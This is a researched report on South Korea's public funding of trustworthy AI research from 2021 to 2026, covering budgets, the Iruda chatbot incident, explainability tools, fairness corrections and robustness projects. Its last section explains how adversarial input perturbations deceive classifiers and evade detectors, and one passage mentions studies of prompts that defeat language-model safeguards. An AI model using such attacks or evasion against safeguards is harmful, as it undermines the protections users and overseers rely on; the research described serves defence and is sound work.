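# South Korea's public funding of trustworthy AI research, 2021 to 2026

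## The ministry, its funding agency and the 2021 strategy for trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI loosely means AI that people have good reason to rely on because its decisions can be explained, it does not discriminate against particular groups, and it keeps working when someone tries to trick it. In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) makes policy on trustworthy AI and funds research. Its agency, the Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP), plans the ministry's ICT research projects, awards them and evaluates the results.

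Several ministries jointly issued the government's plan for this research, the *Strategy to Realise Trustworthy AI* (신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안), 2021), on 13 May 2021. For 2022 to 2026, they planned 45 billion won (about 40 million US dollars at the time) for research on explainability and 20 billion won for research on fairness. A third project, on robustness against attack, had no budget yet.

### How a project gets its money

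A grant normally starts when IITP publishes a call with a research topic, a period and a budget. Universities, institutes and companies bid for it, usually as a consortium with one lead institution. The winning consortium signs an agreement that covers several years. Longer projects run in stages, and at the end of a stage reviewers assess whether the team should continue and on what terms.

The explainability project that began in 2017 had a typical consortium. Choi Jae-sik, a computer scientist at UNIST (a science and technology university in Ulsan), led a team of professors from UNIST, KAIST, Korea University and Yonsei University and one AI company, according to Korea Biomedical Review. For the next round, the ministry selected KAIST's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center. KAIST gives the award as 13 billion won over 57 months, from April 2022 to December 2026 according to Choi's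 slides. The award is less than a third of the 45 billion won in the strategy, so a planned sum is a poor guide to what any one team received.

Multi-year agreements also commit part of future budgets. The government's 2021 plan for ICT research, *ICT 분야별 세부사업 추진계획*, lists continuing and new projects in separate columns. Its programme for next-generation core AI technology had 14.02 billion won that year. Continuing projects and overheads took 7.72 billion, including 260 million for planning, evaluation and administration, which left 6.3 billion for new work. In another AI programme in the same plan, teams competed in public rounds on problems such as disaster response. The best teams won research money for the following year, and a team that lost in one round could enter the next.

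In 2021, a public research programme that cost at least 50 billion won, with at least 30 billion of it from the state, had to pass a preliminary feasibility study before it could receive a budget and IITP could open a call. In 2024, for example, the ministry and IITP took K-Cloud, a project on data centres that use Korean AI chips, through such a study, and a government committee on national research projects confirmed the result. Asia Economy's *K-Cloud Project Utilizing Korean AI Semiconductors Passes Preliminary Feasibility Study* (2024) gives the project's total cost as 403.1 billion won, of which 342.6 billion would come from the national budget.

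### Iruda and the ethics standards

In December 2020, the startup Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot it billed as "your first AI friend". Iruda quickly became popular with people in their teens and twenties, but it made hateful remarks about sexual minorities, and some users steered it into sexual conversations. The most damaging charge was that Scatter Lab had trained it on conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk without users' consent, as Cha reported in *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'*. The company withdrew the chatbot after two weeks, according to Cha, or about a month, according to the ministries.

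When this happened, the government already had AI ethics standards, issued in December 2020 and based on three principles: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. From these it derived ten requirements, including accountability, safety and transparency. The 2021 strategy was the plan for implementing the standards, and Cha credits Iruda with giving the discussion its momentum.

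The ministries also cited a recruitment system that Amazon abandoned because it recommended almost only men for technical jobs, and a European energy company whose chief executive sent 220,000 euros to criminals after they imitated his boss's voice with AI. They pointed to a December 2020 poll in which only 55 of 456 Seoul residents and other citizens would let an AI make an important personal decision for them. In a 2020 ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights, South Korea came seventh in the world for government readiness to use AI but 21st of 34 countries for responsible use. Cha reported that the ministry aimed to reach fifth place in responsible use by 2025.

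### What the government meant by trustworthy

The ministries defined trustworthiness as a set of requirements for dealing with AI's risks and technical limits, and for preventing harm as its use spreads. They gave five main elements:

- **Safety:** it is possible to prevent what the system does, on the strength of its judgements and predictions, from harming people or the environment.
- **Explainability:** people can understand the grounds for a judgement or prediction and the process that led to it, or can analyse that process when something goes wrong.
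- **Transparency:** users can know about, check and inspect how the system works and what it consists of.
- **Robustness:** the system keeps the performance and functions its user intended, even under outside interference or in extreme operating conditions.
- **Fairness:** the system does not process data in a way that leads to conclusions containing discrimination or bias against particular groups.

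Privacy and sustainability were still under discussion as possible additions.

The definition of explainability contains an "or", so a bank's credit model could qualify either by giving the applicant reasons or by letting engineers reconstruct a bad decision afterwards. These are quite different research problems, and the applicant may care only about the first. The definition of fairness is even less specific, since it gives no measure of bias. Researchers have to choose a measure for each use, and a system that passes on one can fail on another.

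### Three parts and a division of labour

The strategy has three parts and ten tasks. The parts cover building trustworthy systems, using them safely, and public awareness and ethics.

For companies that build AI, the ministries planned a sequence of development, verification and certification. A guidebook would list the technical and ethical requirements. A verification framework would supply the procedures, test items and methods for checking whether a product met them, and a product that passed could obtain a certificate. Small firms would get an online platform that offered training data, computing power and verification in one place. This part of the strategy also includes research on the underlying technology.

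The measures for safe use include standards for training data, assessments of AI's social impact, and a legal category of high-risk AI. Companies would have to notify people before using a high-risk system to serve them. Cha reported that people could then refuse the system, ask for an explanation or object to the result, but the strategy only proposes reviewing these three rights in the medium to long term, including their technical feasibility. The explainability research therefore had a possible legal use, since a government can hardly require companies to explain decisions without a workable method for doing so.

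The awareness part consists of ethics courses, checklists for developers and users, and a public forum.

The ministries divided the work among MSIT's agencies and partner bodies as follows:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| IITP | Research and development on trustworthiness |
| Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, with an AI industry association | Verification framework and voluntary certification |
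| Korea Information Society Development Institute | Ethics checklists and support for ethics education |
| Software Policy and Research Institute | Surveys of policy and of the AI industry |
| National Information Society Agency | High-risk categories and support for legal reform |

IITP's research and TTA's framework were thus separate tasks from the start. A method from an IITP project would become a test in TTA's framework only if someone added it. TTA and the ministry published an early version of the guidebook, *2022 신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 개발 안내서(안)* (2022), before the new research projects had time to produce much.

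The ministries planned for certification to be voluntary and run by industry bodies. They cited the young market, the wide differences between products, and the principles that companies such as Kakao and Naver had already adopted. They left open the possibility of government certification in fields such as medicine and transport, where a failure can injure people. According to Asia Economy's *Seeking Human-Centered AI*, the ministry had taken a similar position at a seminar on AI ethics policy, where it said it wanted a balanced policy that would not let ethical issues hold back an industry still in its growth stage.

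That balance is open to doubt. The strategy cites a December 2020 survey in which respondents thought that safe development needed government regulation and that regulation did not hold technology back. Although a chatbot had caused the scandal, the ministries used chatbots as their example of a low-risk product. In their sample list of five safety checks, a self-driving car needs all five, while a chatbot needs only the exclusion of abnormal data from training. None of the five would have dealt with Scatter Lab's use of private messages. However, the list only illustrated the safety element, and the ministries named chatbots among the first products on which they would try out certification.

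Chung and You (2021), of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, a state research institute, argued in *인간과 인공지능(AI)의 공존을 위한 사회·윤리적 쟁점* that trustworthy AI needs social and ethical discussion alongside technical work. They suggested a governance structure for reaching public agreement, and saw AI ethics as a debate about the ethics of humans, not of machines. The strategy's forum and ethics courses partly address this need, though they are listed without budget figures. At the launch, according to Cha's report, Minister Choi Ki-young emphasized clear standards, which would spare companies and researchers confusion and protect the public from harm.

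### The research plan

Safety and transparency, two of the five elements, had no dedicated project in the research plan. The money was for explainability, fairness and robustness. The ministries compared four existing projects with three new ones:

| Element | Period | Total, billion won | Position in May 2021 | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 2017–2021 | 18.47 | Running | A learning and reasoning framework that can explain its decisions |
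| Fairness | 2019–2022 | 5.01 | Running | Tools to find and reduce bias in models and training data |
| Robustness | 2018–2020 | 1.365 | Period over | Early detection of attacks that deceive an AI system |
| Robustness | 2020–2027 | 4.65 | Running | Automatic detection of security weaknesses in machine-learning models, and defences |
| Explainability | 2022–2026 | 45 | Planned | Explanations for systems built without them |
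| Fairness | 2022–2026 | 20 | Planned | AI that adapts to changing rules at low training cost |
| Robustness | 2022–2026 | Undecided | In design | Defence against attacks that combine several kinds of input |

The existing projects have budgets totaling 29.5 billion won. The strategy does not record what the teams spent. It also leaves some details unresolved. A second table lists the old explainability project at 18.7 billion won. The robustness project is dated 2020 to 2027 but has a stated length of three years, so it is unclear whether its budget of 4.65 billion won covers three years or eight.

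In the old explainability project, researchers had to design a model with explanation in mind, and the result was mostly useful to developers. The new project was to produce a "plug-and-play" component that a company could add to an existing model. It would also fit the explanation to the reader, as a written report for an expert or as a conversation. The ministries' example was an AI insurance adjuster that works out each driver's share of the blame for an accident and writes a report giving its reasons. This is difficult because a component added afterwards has to infer what a finished model is doing, and a fluent report can be wrong about that.

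The existing approach to fairness was to set a measure of bias in advance for each field, such as hiring, medicine or credit scoring, then correct the data and retrain the model on all of it. The planned system would read the relevant rules, identify possible sources of bias itself and choose the adequate repair that needed the fewest resources, perhaps retraining on part of the data or changing part of the algorithm. A recruitment system, for example, could adjust each year as an employer changed its criteria. The system would therefore have to interpret rules as well as obey them, and rules on discrimination are often vague.

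The robustness work concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that the system misreads it. In the strategy's example, an image classifier labels a photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence, then a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a little noise is added. The existing projects dealt with attacks on systems that use one kind of input, and the new one would cover systems such as robots, which combine images, sound and location.

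The ministries marked the 45 and 20 billion won as amounts that had passed a preliminary feasibility study. Cha called them budgets allocated for the next five years, but that is too strong, because passing the study only makes a budget possible, and the yearly appropriations and awards come afterwards. Neither sum alone reaches the 50 billion won threshold for such a study, so the two projects very likely passed as parts of a larger programme. This was probably the ministry's programme for human-centred core AI technology (사람중심인공지능핵심원천기술개발), but the link is unconfirmed. The strategy doesn't give the programme's name, total cost or date of approval, though the approval must have come before 13 May 2021.

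### How much money this was

The two planned budgets come to 65 billion won, or 13 billion a year. The yearly average would rise from about 3.7 billion won to 9 billion for explainability, and from about 1.25 billion to 4 billion for fairness. The combined 13 billion a year is still only about 1% of IITP's 2021 budget of 1.38 trillion won. The 2021 ICT research plan allocated 17.2 billion won that year to the new programme on 6G mobile networks and 72.8 billion to core information-security technology.

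The ministries argued for more research by citing foreign spending. They put spending by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on transparent, robust and safe AI at 183 billion won for 2017 to 2021. For the US standards institute NIST, they gave a figure of 28 billion won in 2021 alone, nearly as much as the combined budgets of all four existing Korean projects. For the European Union, they gave 44.3 billion won, from its Horizon 2020 research programme. They concluded that South Korea's technical base was weak.

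Even after the planned increase, South Korea would spend 13 billion won a year, against DARPA's 36.6 billion. The European comparison is much less convincing. The strategy dates the EU's 44.3 billion won to 2020–2024 on one page and to 2018–2024 on another, so the yearly average is either 8.9 or 6.3 billion. Either figure would mean that South Korea was about to outspend the EU, which is hard to believe. More likely, the ministries counted only a handful of European grants. Their two examples are an 8 million euro project on a safe, reusable AI platform and a 4.4 million euro project on federated learning, a way of training a model without pooling people's private data. Horizon 2020 spending also excludes what France, Germany and the other member states spent from their own budgets.

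## Explainability research, 2017 to 2026

Explainability had the largest budget in the 2021 plan, and Choi's group has led both of the ministry's main projects on it. The group's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Center opened at UNIST in September 2017 and moved to KAIST in January 2020. Later that year KAIST reported about 250 researchers across the partner institutions.

### The first project

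The first project ran from July 2017 to December 2021. UNIST argued that AI could analyse data accurately but did not explain its results, which kept it out of fields such as diagnosis and finance. The team planned software that would learn how causes and results change together, and would imitate the way people explain things in words and pictures. In medicine, it would use health records and brain scans to diagnose diseases such as pancreatic cancer and dementia, and explain each diagnosis. In finance, it would write a report on each decision to buy or sell shares or raw materials.

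The state offered up to 15 billion won, according to UNIST (2017), and the city of Ulsan added 400 million, partly hoping for better raw-material price forecasts for local industry. An English release from UNIST gives the state's figure as 1.5 billion won, but this is almost certainly an error, since both Korean releases give 15 billion. The 2021 strategy gives a higher total of 18.47 billion. The difference may include company contributions or a later increase, but there seems to be no public explanation.

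Choi's 2022 slides list the project's output as 87 papers at leading AI conferences, 45 journal papers, 44 open-source projects and 37 patents, two of them registered. They also list 11 industrial projects, in areas including steelmaking, intensive-care monitoring and credit rating. These are the team's own counts. Choi gives no results on whether the explanations helped doctors or lenders make better decisions, which was the aim of the medical and financial work.

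The slides include one finding of practical importance: compressing a neural network to reduce the computing power it needs can make the explanations of its outputs worse. Choi shows this at 50% compression and presents a 2020 KAIST method that preserves the explanations. Without such a method, a company that checked explanations on the full model and then released a compressed version could give customers bad explanations.

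### Money and members of the second project

The second project runs from April 2022 to December 2026 under IITP grant RS-2022-II220984. KAIST reported an award of 13 billion won. Choi's 2025 slides, *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the government's investment in explainable AI as 45 billion won, the same figure as in the 2021 strategy.

The most likely explanation is that KAIST's 13 billion won pays for one research task and the 45 billion covers several. KAIST described its award as money for a plug-and-play platform, while the grant's title is broader and includes personalised explanations and ways of verifying them. This is an inference, and the other 32 billion won may have gone to projects outside the grant, or Choi may have repeated the planned figure. There appears to be no public breakdown by task or record of spending.

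OpenXAIProject's *PnPXAI*, the guide to the project's software, names Bohyung Han of Seoul National University as head of Research Task 2 and Myoung-Wan Koo of Sogang University as head of Research Task 3. Han's task contributed to work on Alzheimer's disease that uses counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Koo's task covers the diagnosis of dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or slow. KAIST started the research and presumably leads Task 1.

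Korea University and the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state institute, are also collaborators, but their roles are less clear. The programme for a 2024 workshop, KAIST's *KCC 2024 '설명가능 인공지능(XAI) 워크샵' 논문 모집* (2024), lists Bae Kyung-man of ETRI on the committee with Han and Koo. The workshop ended with a closed meeting for task leaders and researchers, so Bae may lead a fourth task. Korea University researchers presented several papers on counterfactual explanations at the workshop, and ETRI researchers presented work on language models and on police emergency dispatch.

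### How attribution methods work

The project's software relies mostly on attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The result is a heat map for an image, or a ranking of factors such as income and debt for a loan application.

Some methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, hide or change parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they work with any model. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides the score among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the input, so it needs access to the network's interior. Two methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction.

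KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a fraud model gives a score of 1 when one or both of two warning signs are present, and 0 otherwise. Each sign adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each gets 0.5.

That may undervalue both signs, since either was enough. Choi's slides describe a 2025 variant that he developed with Wonjoon Chang and Myeongjin Lee. The three researchers rewrite the Shapley value as what a feature adds alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions with other features. For two features, the interaction is the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. Here that is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The variant ignores negative interactions, so each warning sign gets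 the full 1. The credits then add up to 2 although the model's score is only 1, so the variant loses one of the Shapley value's main attractions, which is that the credits add up to the score. But Choi reports that far fewer features are needed to recover the model's original decision.

### PnPXAI, step by step

An engineer who wants to explain a model has to choose a method, adapt it to the model and judge the result. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool whose five modules automate all three steps once the user supplies a model and some data.

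The detector traces the model's structure and records which kinds of layer it contains. The recommender then looks up which methods suit both that structure and the type of data. In the paper's example, the model is ResNet50, a convolutional network, and the task is answering questions about images, so a method has to handle both pictures and text:

| Methods | Data they handle | Networks they handle | Result |
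|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Images, text, tables, time series | All types, including decision trees | Recommended |
| Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, LRP, RAP | Images, text, time series | All types except decision trees | Recommended |
| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Images, time series | Convolutional | Excluded: no text |
| AttentionRollout, TransformerAttribution | Images, text | Transformers | Excluded: wrong network |
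| FullGrad | Images, text, time series | All types except decision trees | Fits, but missing from the paper's list |

This leaves the nine methods that Kim and colleagues list. By their compatibility table there should be ten, and they don't explain why FullGrad is missing. The table only rules out methods that can't run and doesn't rank the rest.

The explainer module holds the methods themselves and applies the ones on the list. The evaluator then scores each explanation for three properties:

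- **Correctness:** the explanation is accurate about the model's behaviour. The main score is the area between perturbation curves (ABPC). The usual way to calculate it is to remove features from the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and then to repeat this starting with the lowest. If the ranking is right, the model's output falls quickly the first time and slowly the second, which leaves a wide gap between the two curves.
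- **Continuity:** similar inputs get similar explanations. The score measures how sensitive an explanation is to small changes in the input.
- **Compactness:** the explanation is concise. The score is better when a few features carry most of the credit.

Only correctness measures how well an explanation reflects the model. A heat map that never changed would have perfect continuity, and one that always highlighted a single random pixel would be very compact. Kim and colleagues measure correctness with ABPC, but the source they cite for it is a paper on demographic parity, a fairness criterion, apparently because a score in that paper has the same abbreviation.

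Last, the optimizer tries different settings for each method, such as how LIME divides an image into patches, and keeps the settings that score best on a chosen measure (ABPC by default).

### What the tests can show

Kim and colleagues tried the tool on liver tumours first. They took CT scans that seven hospitals and research institutions had labelled, cut them into two-dimensional slices and trained a ResNet50 to sort the slices into "tumor" and "normal". The tool chose settings by ABPC, without using the labels. The researchers then measured how much of each heat map's total score, and how many of its strongest points, lay inside the liver. Both measures rose after optimization for most methods, especially LIME and KernelSHAP.

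This is decent evidence that the optimizer does something useful, because the researchers checked it with a different measure from the one it improved. It is weaker evidence that the heat maps locate tumours, because the researchers counted the whole liver, including healthy tissue, as a correct answer. They reasoned that the model might recognise a normal liver by its shape. A heat map could therefore score well without highlighting any tumour. If the model had learned to rely on something outside the liver, a heat map that showed this accurately would score badly.

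The acute kidney injury experiment used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. An eight-layer network received 79 features for each patient and predicted kidney injury within seven days of admission. Four attribution methods then ranked the features. All four placed creatinine and estimated filtration rate, two standard markers of kidney trouble, in the top five, and two also placed a third marker, blood urea nitrogen, there. LIME and Integrated Gradients were best at finding the known markers and also had the highest ABPC scores.

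Kim and colleagues conclude that this agreement with medical knowledge verifies the model's correctness, but it only makes the explanation plausible. A program that ignored the model and printed the markers from a textbook would pass the same test. The match with ABPC is more interesting because ABPC depends on the model, but a comparison of four methods on one network is weak evidence.

In the bank-fraud case, Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool by building a web application on a public dataset of account applications and running it with three kinds of model. This showed that developers can build such an interface with the tool, but the demonstration did not measure whether the explanations were right or helped anyone catch fraud.

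The survey covered 31 machine-learning developers and researchers from five graduate research groups and one company. They rated PnPXAI's four main features between 3.94 and 4.13 out of 5, with automatic recommendation the highest. Of the 27 who had used explanation methods before, 70% said the explanations were hard to trust, 51.9% that they were hard to understand, and 48.1% that a method was hard to find and apply. PnPXAI mostly solves the third problem. The survey included no patients, loan applicants or doctors, and it did not compare PnPXAI with another tool.

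Choi's team later worked with the online bank KakaoBank to produce explanations faster. Some methods "hide" a feature by replacing it with values from reference cases called baselines, and an accurate explanation may need hundreds or thousands of them. The team found a way to select a few informative baselines and reuse earlier calculations. AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* reports an average speedup of 8.5 times on standard datasets and a maximum of 11. The faster method kept "up to 93.5%" of the original's accuracy. That figure is the best case, and the worst case matters more for a bank, since someone refused a loan could get a quicker but less accurate reason. The IITP project and KakaoBank both supported this work.

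### Reports, dialogue and the reader

PnPXAI mainly produces heat maps, feature rankings and scores, rather than the reports and conversations that the ministries planned in 2021. Users can choose which of the three properties matters most to them, but this limited form of personalisation is mainly for engineers. Kim and colleagues left out measures that need human judgement, so the tool can't test whether readers understand its explanations.

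Choi's work with Seoul National University Bundang Hospital on predicting kidney injury 48 hours ahead comes closest to the promised report. Choi proposes replacing a bare ranking with sentences explaining, for instance, that creatinine matters because its value is abnormal, or that vital signs matter because they have changed sharply. A doctor could check these explanations against the patient's chart. Choi's example uses synthetic data.

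The hospital team also compared its model with 11 people:

| Group | Injuries it caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 specialists | 32% | 47% |
| 4 physicians | 77% | 28% |
| 5 medical students | 60% | 33% |
| AI model | 71% | 38% |

The model balances the two measures best, though two specialists are too few to represent their profession. More importantly for this project, the comparison tests only predictions. To test the explanations, the team would have to give one group of doctors the model's warnings with reasons and another group the warnings alone, then see which group decided better.

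Other researchers focused on the people who receive the explanations. At the KAIST workshop in 2024, a Seoul National University team presented guidelines for designing explanations around users, based on a literature review, and the digital-health company HAII presented a patient-centred medical system. There is little public evidence of the conversational explainer, and the ministries' AI insurance adjuster does not appear among the use cases for PnPXAI.

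### From heat maps to circuits

Attribution methods show which parts of an input mattered, but not what the network did with them. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) searches image models for groups of connected neurons that represent a concept such as "flag" or "wheel".

The method starts with neurons whose response to an image is in the top 1% across all images. It sets one of these neurons to zero and measures how much the response of each neuron in the next layer drops. A connection counts only if the drop is large and the two neurons respond to many of the same images. The second condition removes strong connections that make no sense to a person. Repeating this layer by layer produces a circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

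To check the circuits, Kwon and colleagues switched off the neurons in them and recorded the model's raw score for its answer, averaged over 100 images. In ResNet50, the score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. It fell to 15.66 when they switched off the same number of random neurons, and to 16.12 when they switched off neurons from outside the circuits. The effect was much weaker in MobileNetV3, a smaller network, where the score fell from 17.34 to 12.95. This is better evidence than agreement with medical markers because the researchers changed the network and measured the result.

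The method can also help diagnose errors. When ResNet50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball, suppressing a circuit for soccer-ball features raised the score for the right answer. In a study with 33 participants, 70% thought the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than an earlier one. However, a rival method did slightly better when the researchers removed or added individual connections, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge some strong connections remain hard to interpret. They also credit funding from two other IITP grants and a defence research centre, so the explainability project paid for only part of this work.

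PnPXAI was designed for models that classify or predict, and Kim and colleagues left generative language models to future work. The centre's researchers have already begun studying language models. In 2024 they presented papers on how these models refuse requests and on how unfinished prompts can defeat their safeguards. In December 2025, KAIST devoted two days of a five-day tutorial series to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the causal steps inside a model (KAIST, 2025). One talk covered a KAIST method for tracing those steps through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Choi's 2025 slides end with research questions about how to find, control and correct units that "behave badly" in language models, and this work is still far from producing a component that companies can plug in.

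### Outputs and the international standard

For the second project, Choi's slides list 106 papers at leading conferences, 54 in highly ranked journals, 51 patent applications and 12 briefings or tutorials. Since researchers often acknowledge several grants on one paper, as Kwon and colleagues did, these counts don't measure what this grant alone produced. The most accessible output is PnPXAI, which KAIST released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can use and modify it for free.

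Choi also lists leadership of the first international standard on explainable AI, ISO/IEC TS 6254, which covers the aims and methods of explaining machine-learning models. Jaeho Lee of the University of Seoul led the proposal, which Choi's slides show at the new-proposal stage on 16 November 2020, more than a year before the second project began. Choi reports that the standards committee adopted the proposal, but adoption is an early step and doesn't establish that a finished specification followed. A technical specification (TS) also has less standing than a full international standard. A shared vocabulary for explanations would still help a regulator, but it would not determine whether a particular bank's explanation was accurate.

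## Fairness, robustness and verification research, 2018 to 2026

An engineer can test an explanation against the model it describes, but testing fairness first requires someone to decide which differences between groups are unacceptable. Researchers on the ministry's first fairness project made that decision in advance for each field. For the next project, the ministries wanted a system that could make the decision from written rules.

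### Removing bias with fixed measures

A system can be biased against a group even if its data doesn't record who belongs to that group. The ministries cited the algorithm that the British government used to predict grades after university entrance exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm combined teachers' assessments with each school's past results. It gave pupils from state schools and poor areas lower grades than wealthier pupils at private schools, and the government withdrew it.

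KAIST's fairness project ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of 5.01 billion won. It covered hiring, medicine and credit scoring, and its four steps were to analyse, detect, reduce and remove bias. The researchers chose variables that could introduce bias in each field and defined a mathematical measure for them. In medicine, these variables included region, education and appearance.

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from cities and 45 of 100 from the countryside. Demographic parity, which compares approval rates, would show a bias of 15 percentage points. But if the 105 people approved are exactly the ones who would repay, equalized odds, which compares error rates, would show no bias, because the lender made no mistakes in either group. Software can calculate both measures, but choosing between them is a policy decision.

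Closing the gap can also create unfairness within a group. If the lender approved 15 more rural applicants at random, the two rates would be equal, but a rural applicant with poor credit might get a loan while a better-qualified neighbour did not. *Within-group fairness* (2023) studies this kind of unfairness and acknowledges support from the project under IITP grant 2019-0-01396.

### When the data or the rules change

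The ministries planned the 20-billion-won successor to make updating a model cheaper when the criteria change. The successor's lead institution and actual award are unconfirmed.

Steven Euijong Whang's Data Intelligence Lab at KAIST has worked on two closely related problems, though it is also unconfirmed whether the successor's budget paid for either. The first is that patterns of bias change over time. Asia Economy's *KAIST Develops Model Training Technology to Correct AI 'Bias'* gives the example of a company that used to hire mainly people of one race, so its old records show a strong link between race and hiring. If that link has since weakened, a model trained on those records may be inaccurate and unfair today, even if the engineers used a fair training method.

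Whang's team changes the mix of records before training, so that the previously dominant race makes up less of the data. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 past hires were of one race, but the current split is 60 to 40. The company could match the current split by keeping 30 of the 80 records and all 20 of the others. This simple version requires the company to know how hiring has changed and to discard half of its records.

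The second problem arises when a model learns new categories. If it is trained only on the new data, it gradually forgets the old categories, and it may forget more about some groups than others. A model that was 90% accurate for both men and women might become 85% accurate for men and 65% accurate for women. KAIST (2025) describes a method by the doctoral students Jaeyoung Park and Minsu Kim that sets how much each training example influences the model, based on both accuracy and fairness.

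These methods help with changing data, but they cover only part of what the ministries planned. A person still has to read the rules and turn them into a measure. That may be for the best, since misreading a discrimination rule could affect every applicant.

The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), a state research institute, has run a similar project since April 2025, which aims to produce a "self-evolving" platform that detects, corrects and explains bias. *Research Projects*, a web page by a researcher on the project, describes work on image generators and on models that combine images with text. The project also collects people's preferences to check whether the automatic tests reflect different views of fairness. The page credits the Korean government but doesn't name an agency or amount, so the money may not come from IITP.

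### How a fairness correction works

*Fairness Through Matching* (2025) describes one correction method in full, as an example of what an engineer can do once someone has chosen a fairness measure. It is unconfirmed whether IITP funded this work.

The starting point is a weakness of demographic parity. Suppose a model scores four job applicants as follows:

| Applicants | Woman's score | Man's score |
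|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 25, man aged 27 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Woman aged 60, man aged 58 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The model treats the younger woman much worse than the younger man, and the older man much worse than the older woman. These differences cancel out in the average scores, which are 0.5 for both women and men, so the model looks fair overall. The paper calls it "subset unfairness" when a model is fair overall but unfair within a smaller group, such as people over 60.

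The method deals with this by comparing similar people. If each woman is paired with the man closest to her in age, the scores differ by 0.6 in both pairs, and the average of 0.6 reveals the unfairness. If the younger woman were paired with the older man, and the older woman with the younger man, both differences would be zero and the measure would not show the unfairness.

Training repeats three steps:

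1. Draw random samples of equal size from the two groups.
2. Calculate the squared distance between every possible pair, using all the features in the data, and give each person one partner so that the total distance is as small as possible. In the example, the sensible pairs have a total of 4 + 4 = 8, and the swapped pairs have 1,089 + 1,089 = 2,178.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its prediction error plus λ times the average difference in score between partners. The engineer chooses λ, and a larger value puts more weight on fairness.

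The paper also proves a limit on how unfair the model can be within any subset of people:

gap in the subset ≤ L × √C + D + U × δ

C is the average squared distance between partners, and L limits how quickly the model's score can change with a person's features. D measures how different the two groups are within the subset, δ is the largest average difference in score allowed between partners, and U is a constant. The first term is small when partners are close, and the last is small when training succeeds. The engineer can't control D, so the guarantee is weak if, for example, the women over 60 in the data are very different from the men over 60.

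The researchers tested Matching on four public datasets, using 80% of each for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results of five runs. They compared it with Reduction, which turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems; Reg, which adds a penalty for the gap between group averages; and Adv, which trains the model so that its predictions don't reveal a person's group. Matching was mostly more accurate than Reg and Adv at the same level of fairness. On most datasets it was not significantly worse than Reduction, the best of the other three. On the German dataset Matching was the most accurate, and Reduction couldn't bring the gap below 0.06.

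The main advantage was in subsets. On the Dutch dataset, the researchers set all four models to the same overall gap of 0.120 between the average scores of men and women, then measured the gap separately by marital status:

| Method | Gap among married people | Gap among unmarried people |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 0.182 | 0.045 |
| Reg | 0.164 | 0.062 |
| Adv | 0.187 | 0.098 |
| Matching | 0.152 | 0.036 |

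Matching has the smallest gap in both columns, even though training treated only gender as a sensitive attribute. This is good evidence that comparing similar people helps. However, the gap among married people is still more than four times that among unmarried people, so a company that reported only the overall figure would hide a large difference.

A second version adds a penalty for pairing people with different true outcomes, such as someone who repaid a loan and someone who didn't, which moves the method closer to equalized odds. On the Adult dataset, with the difference in approval rates fixed at 3.3 percentage points, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 81.0%. The gap between the groups' true positive rates fell from 5.2 to 4.3 points, while the gap between their false positive rates rose from 1.2 to 1.3.

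On this dataset, changing the permitted difference affected accuracy more than the choice between the two versions did. When the researchers allowed a difference of 5.4 points, the original version's accuracy rose to 82.6%. A regulator would have to decide how much inequality to permit.

### Attacks and defences

An adversarial attack exploits a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. An image classifier calculates its answer from thousands of pixel values, and an attacker with access to the model can work out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score for a wrong answer. If an image has 10,000 pixels and a change too small to see in each one adds 0.001 to the score for "gibbon", the changes together add 10.

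The panda photograph in the 2021 strategy also shows why rejecting uncertain answers can fail as a defence. The classifier was much more confident in the wrong answer, gibbon, than it had been in the right one, panda, so this defence might reject the right answer and accept the wrong one.

The ministry's first robustness project ran from 2018 to 2020 on about 455 million won a year. Its researchers analysed known attacks and developed ways to detect deceptive inputs in advance. The second, with 4.65 billion won from 2020, aims to find weaknesses in machine-learning models automatically and defend against them. Detection protects a model already in use, but an attacker who knows how the detector works can try to design an input that fools both the detector and the model. It is therefore also useful to find weaknesses early, so that developers can repair the model before anyone attacks it.

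The strategy names no lead institution for either project and reports no results, although the first had already ended. The timetable at the end of the strategy also gives 2027 as the second project's final year, so the stated length of three years is probably a mistake or refers to one stage. If the 4.65 billion won covers all eight years, that is only about 580 million won a year.

The planned third project was about robots and other systems that combine several kinds of input. Combining inputs can make an attack harder, since location data might not match a false image. But it also gives an attacker more inputs to change, and a robot that relies too heavily on one of them could still make a dangerous mistake. The ministries wanted the project to cover defence and counterattack, but did not explain what a counterattack would involve.

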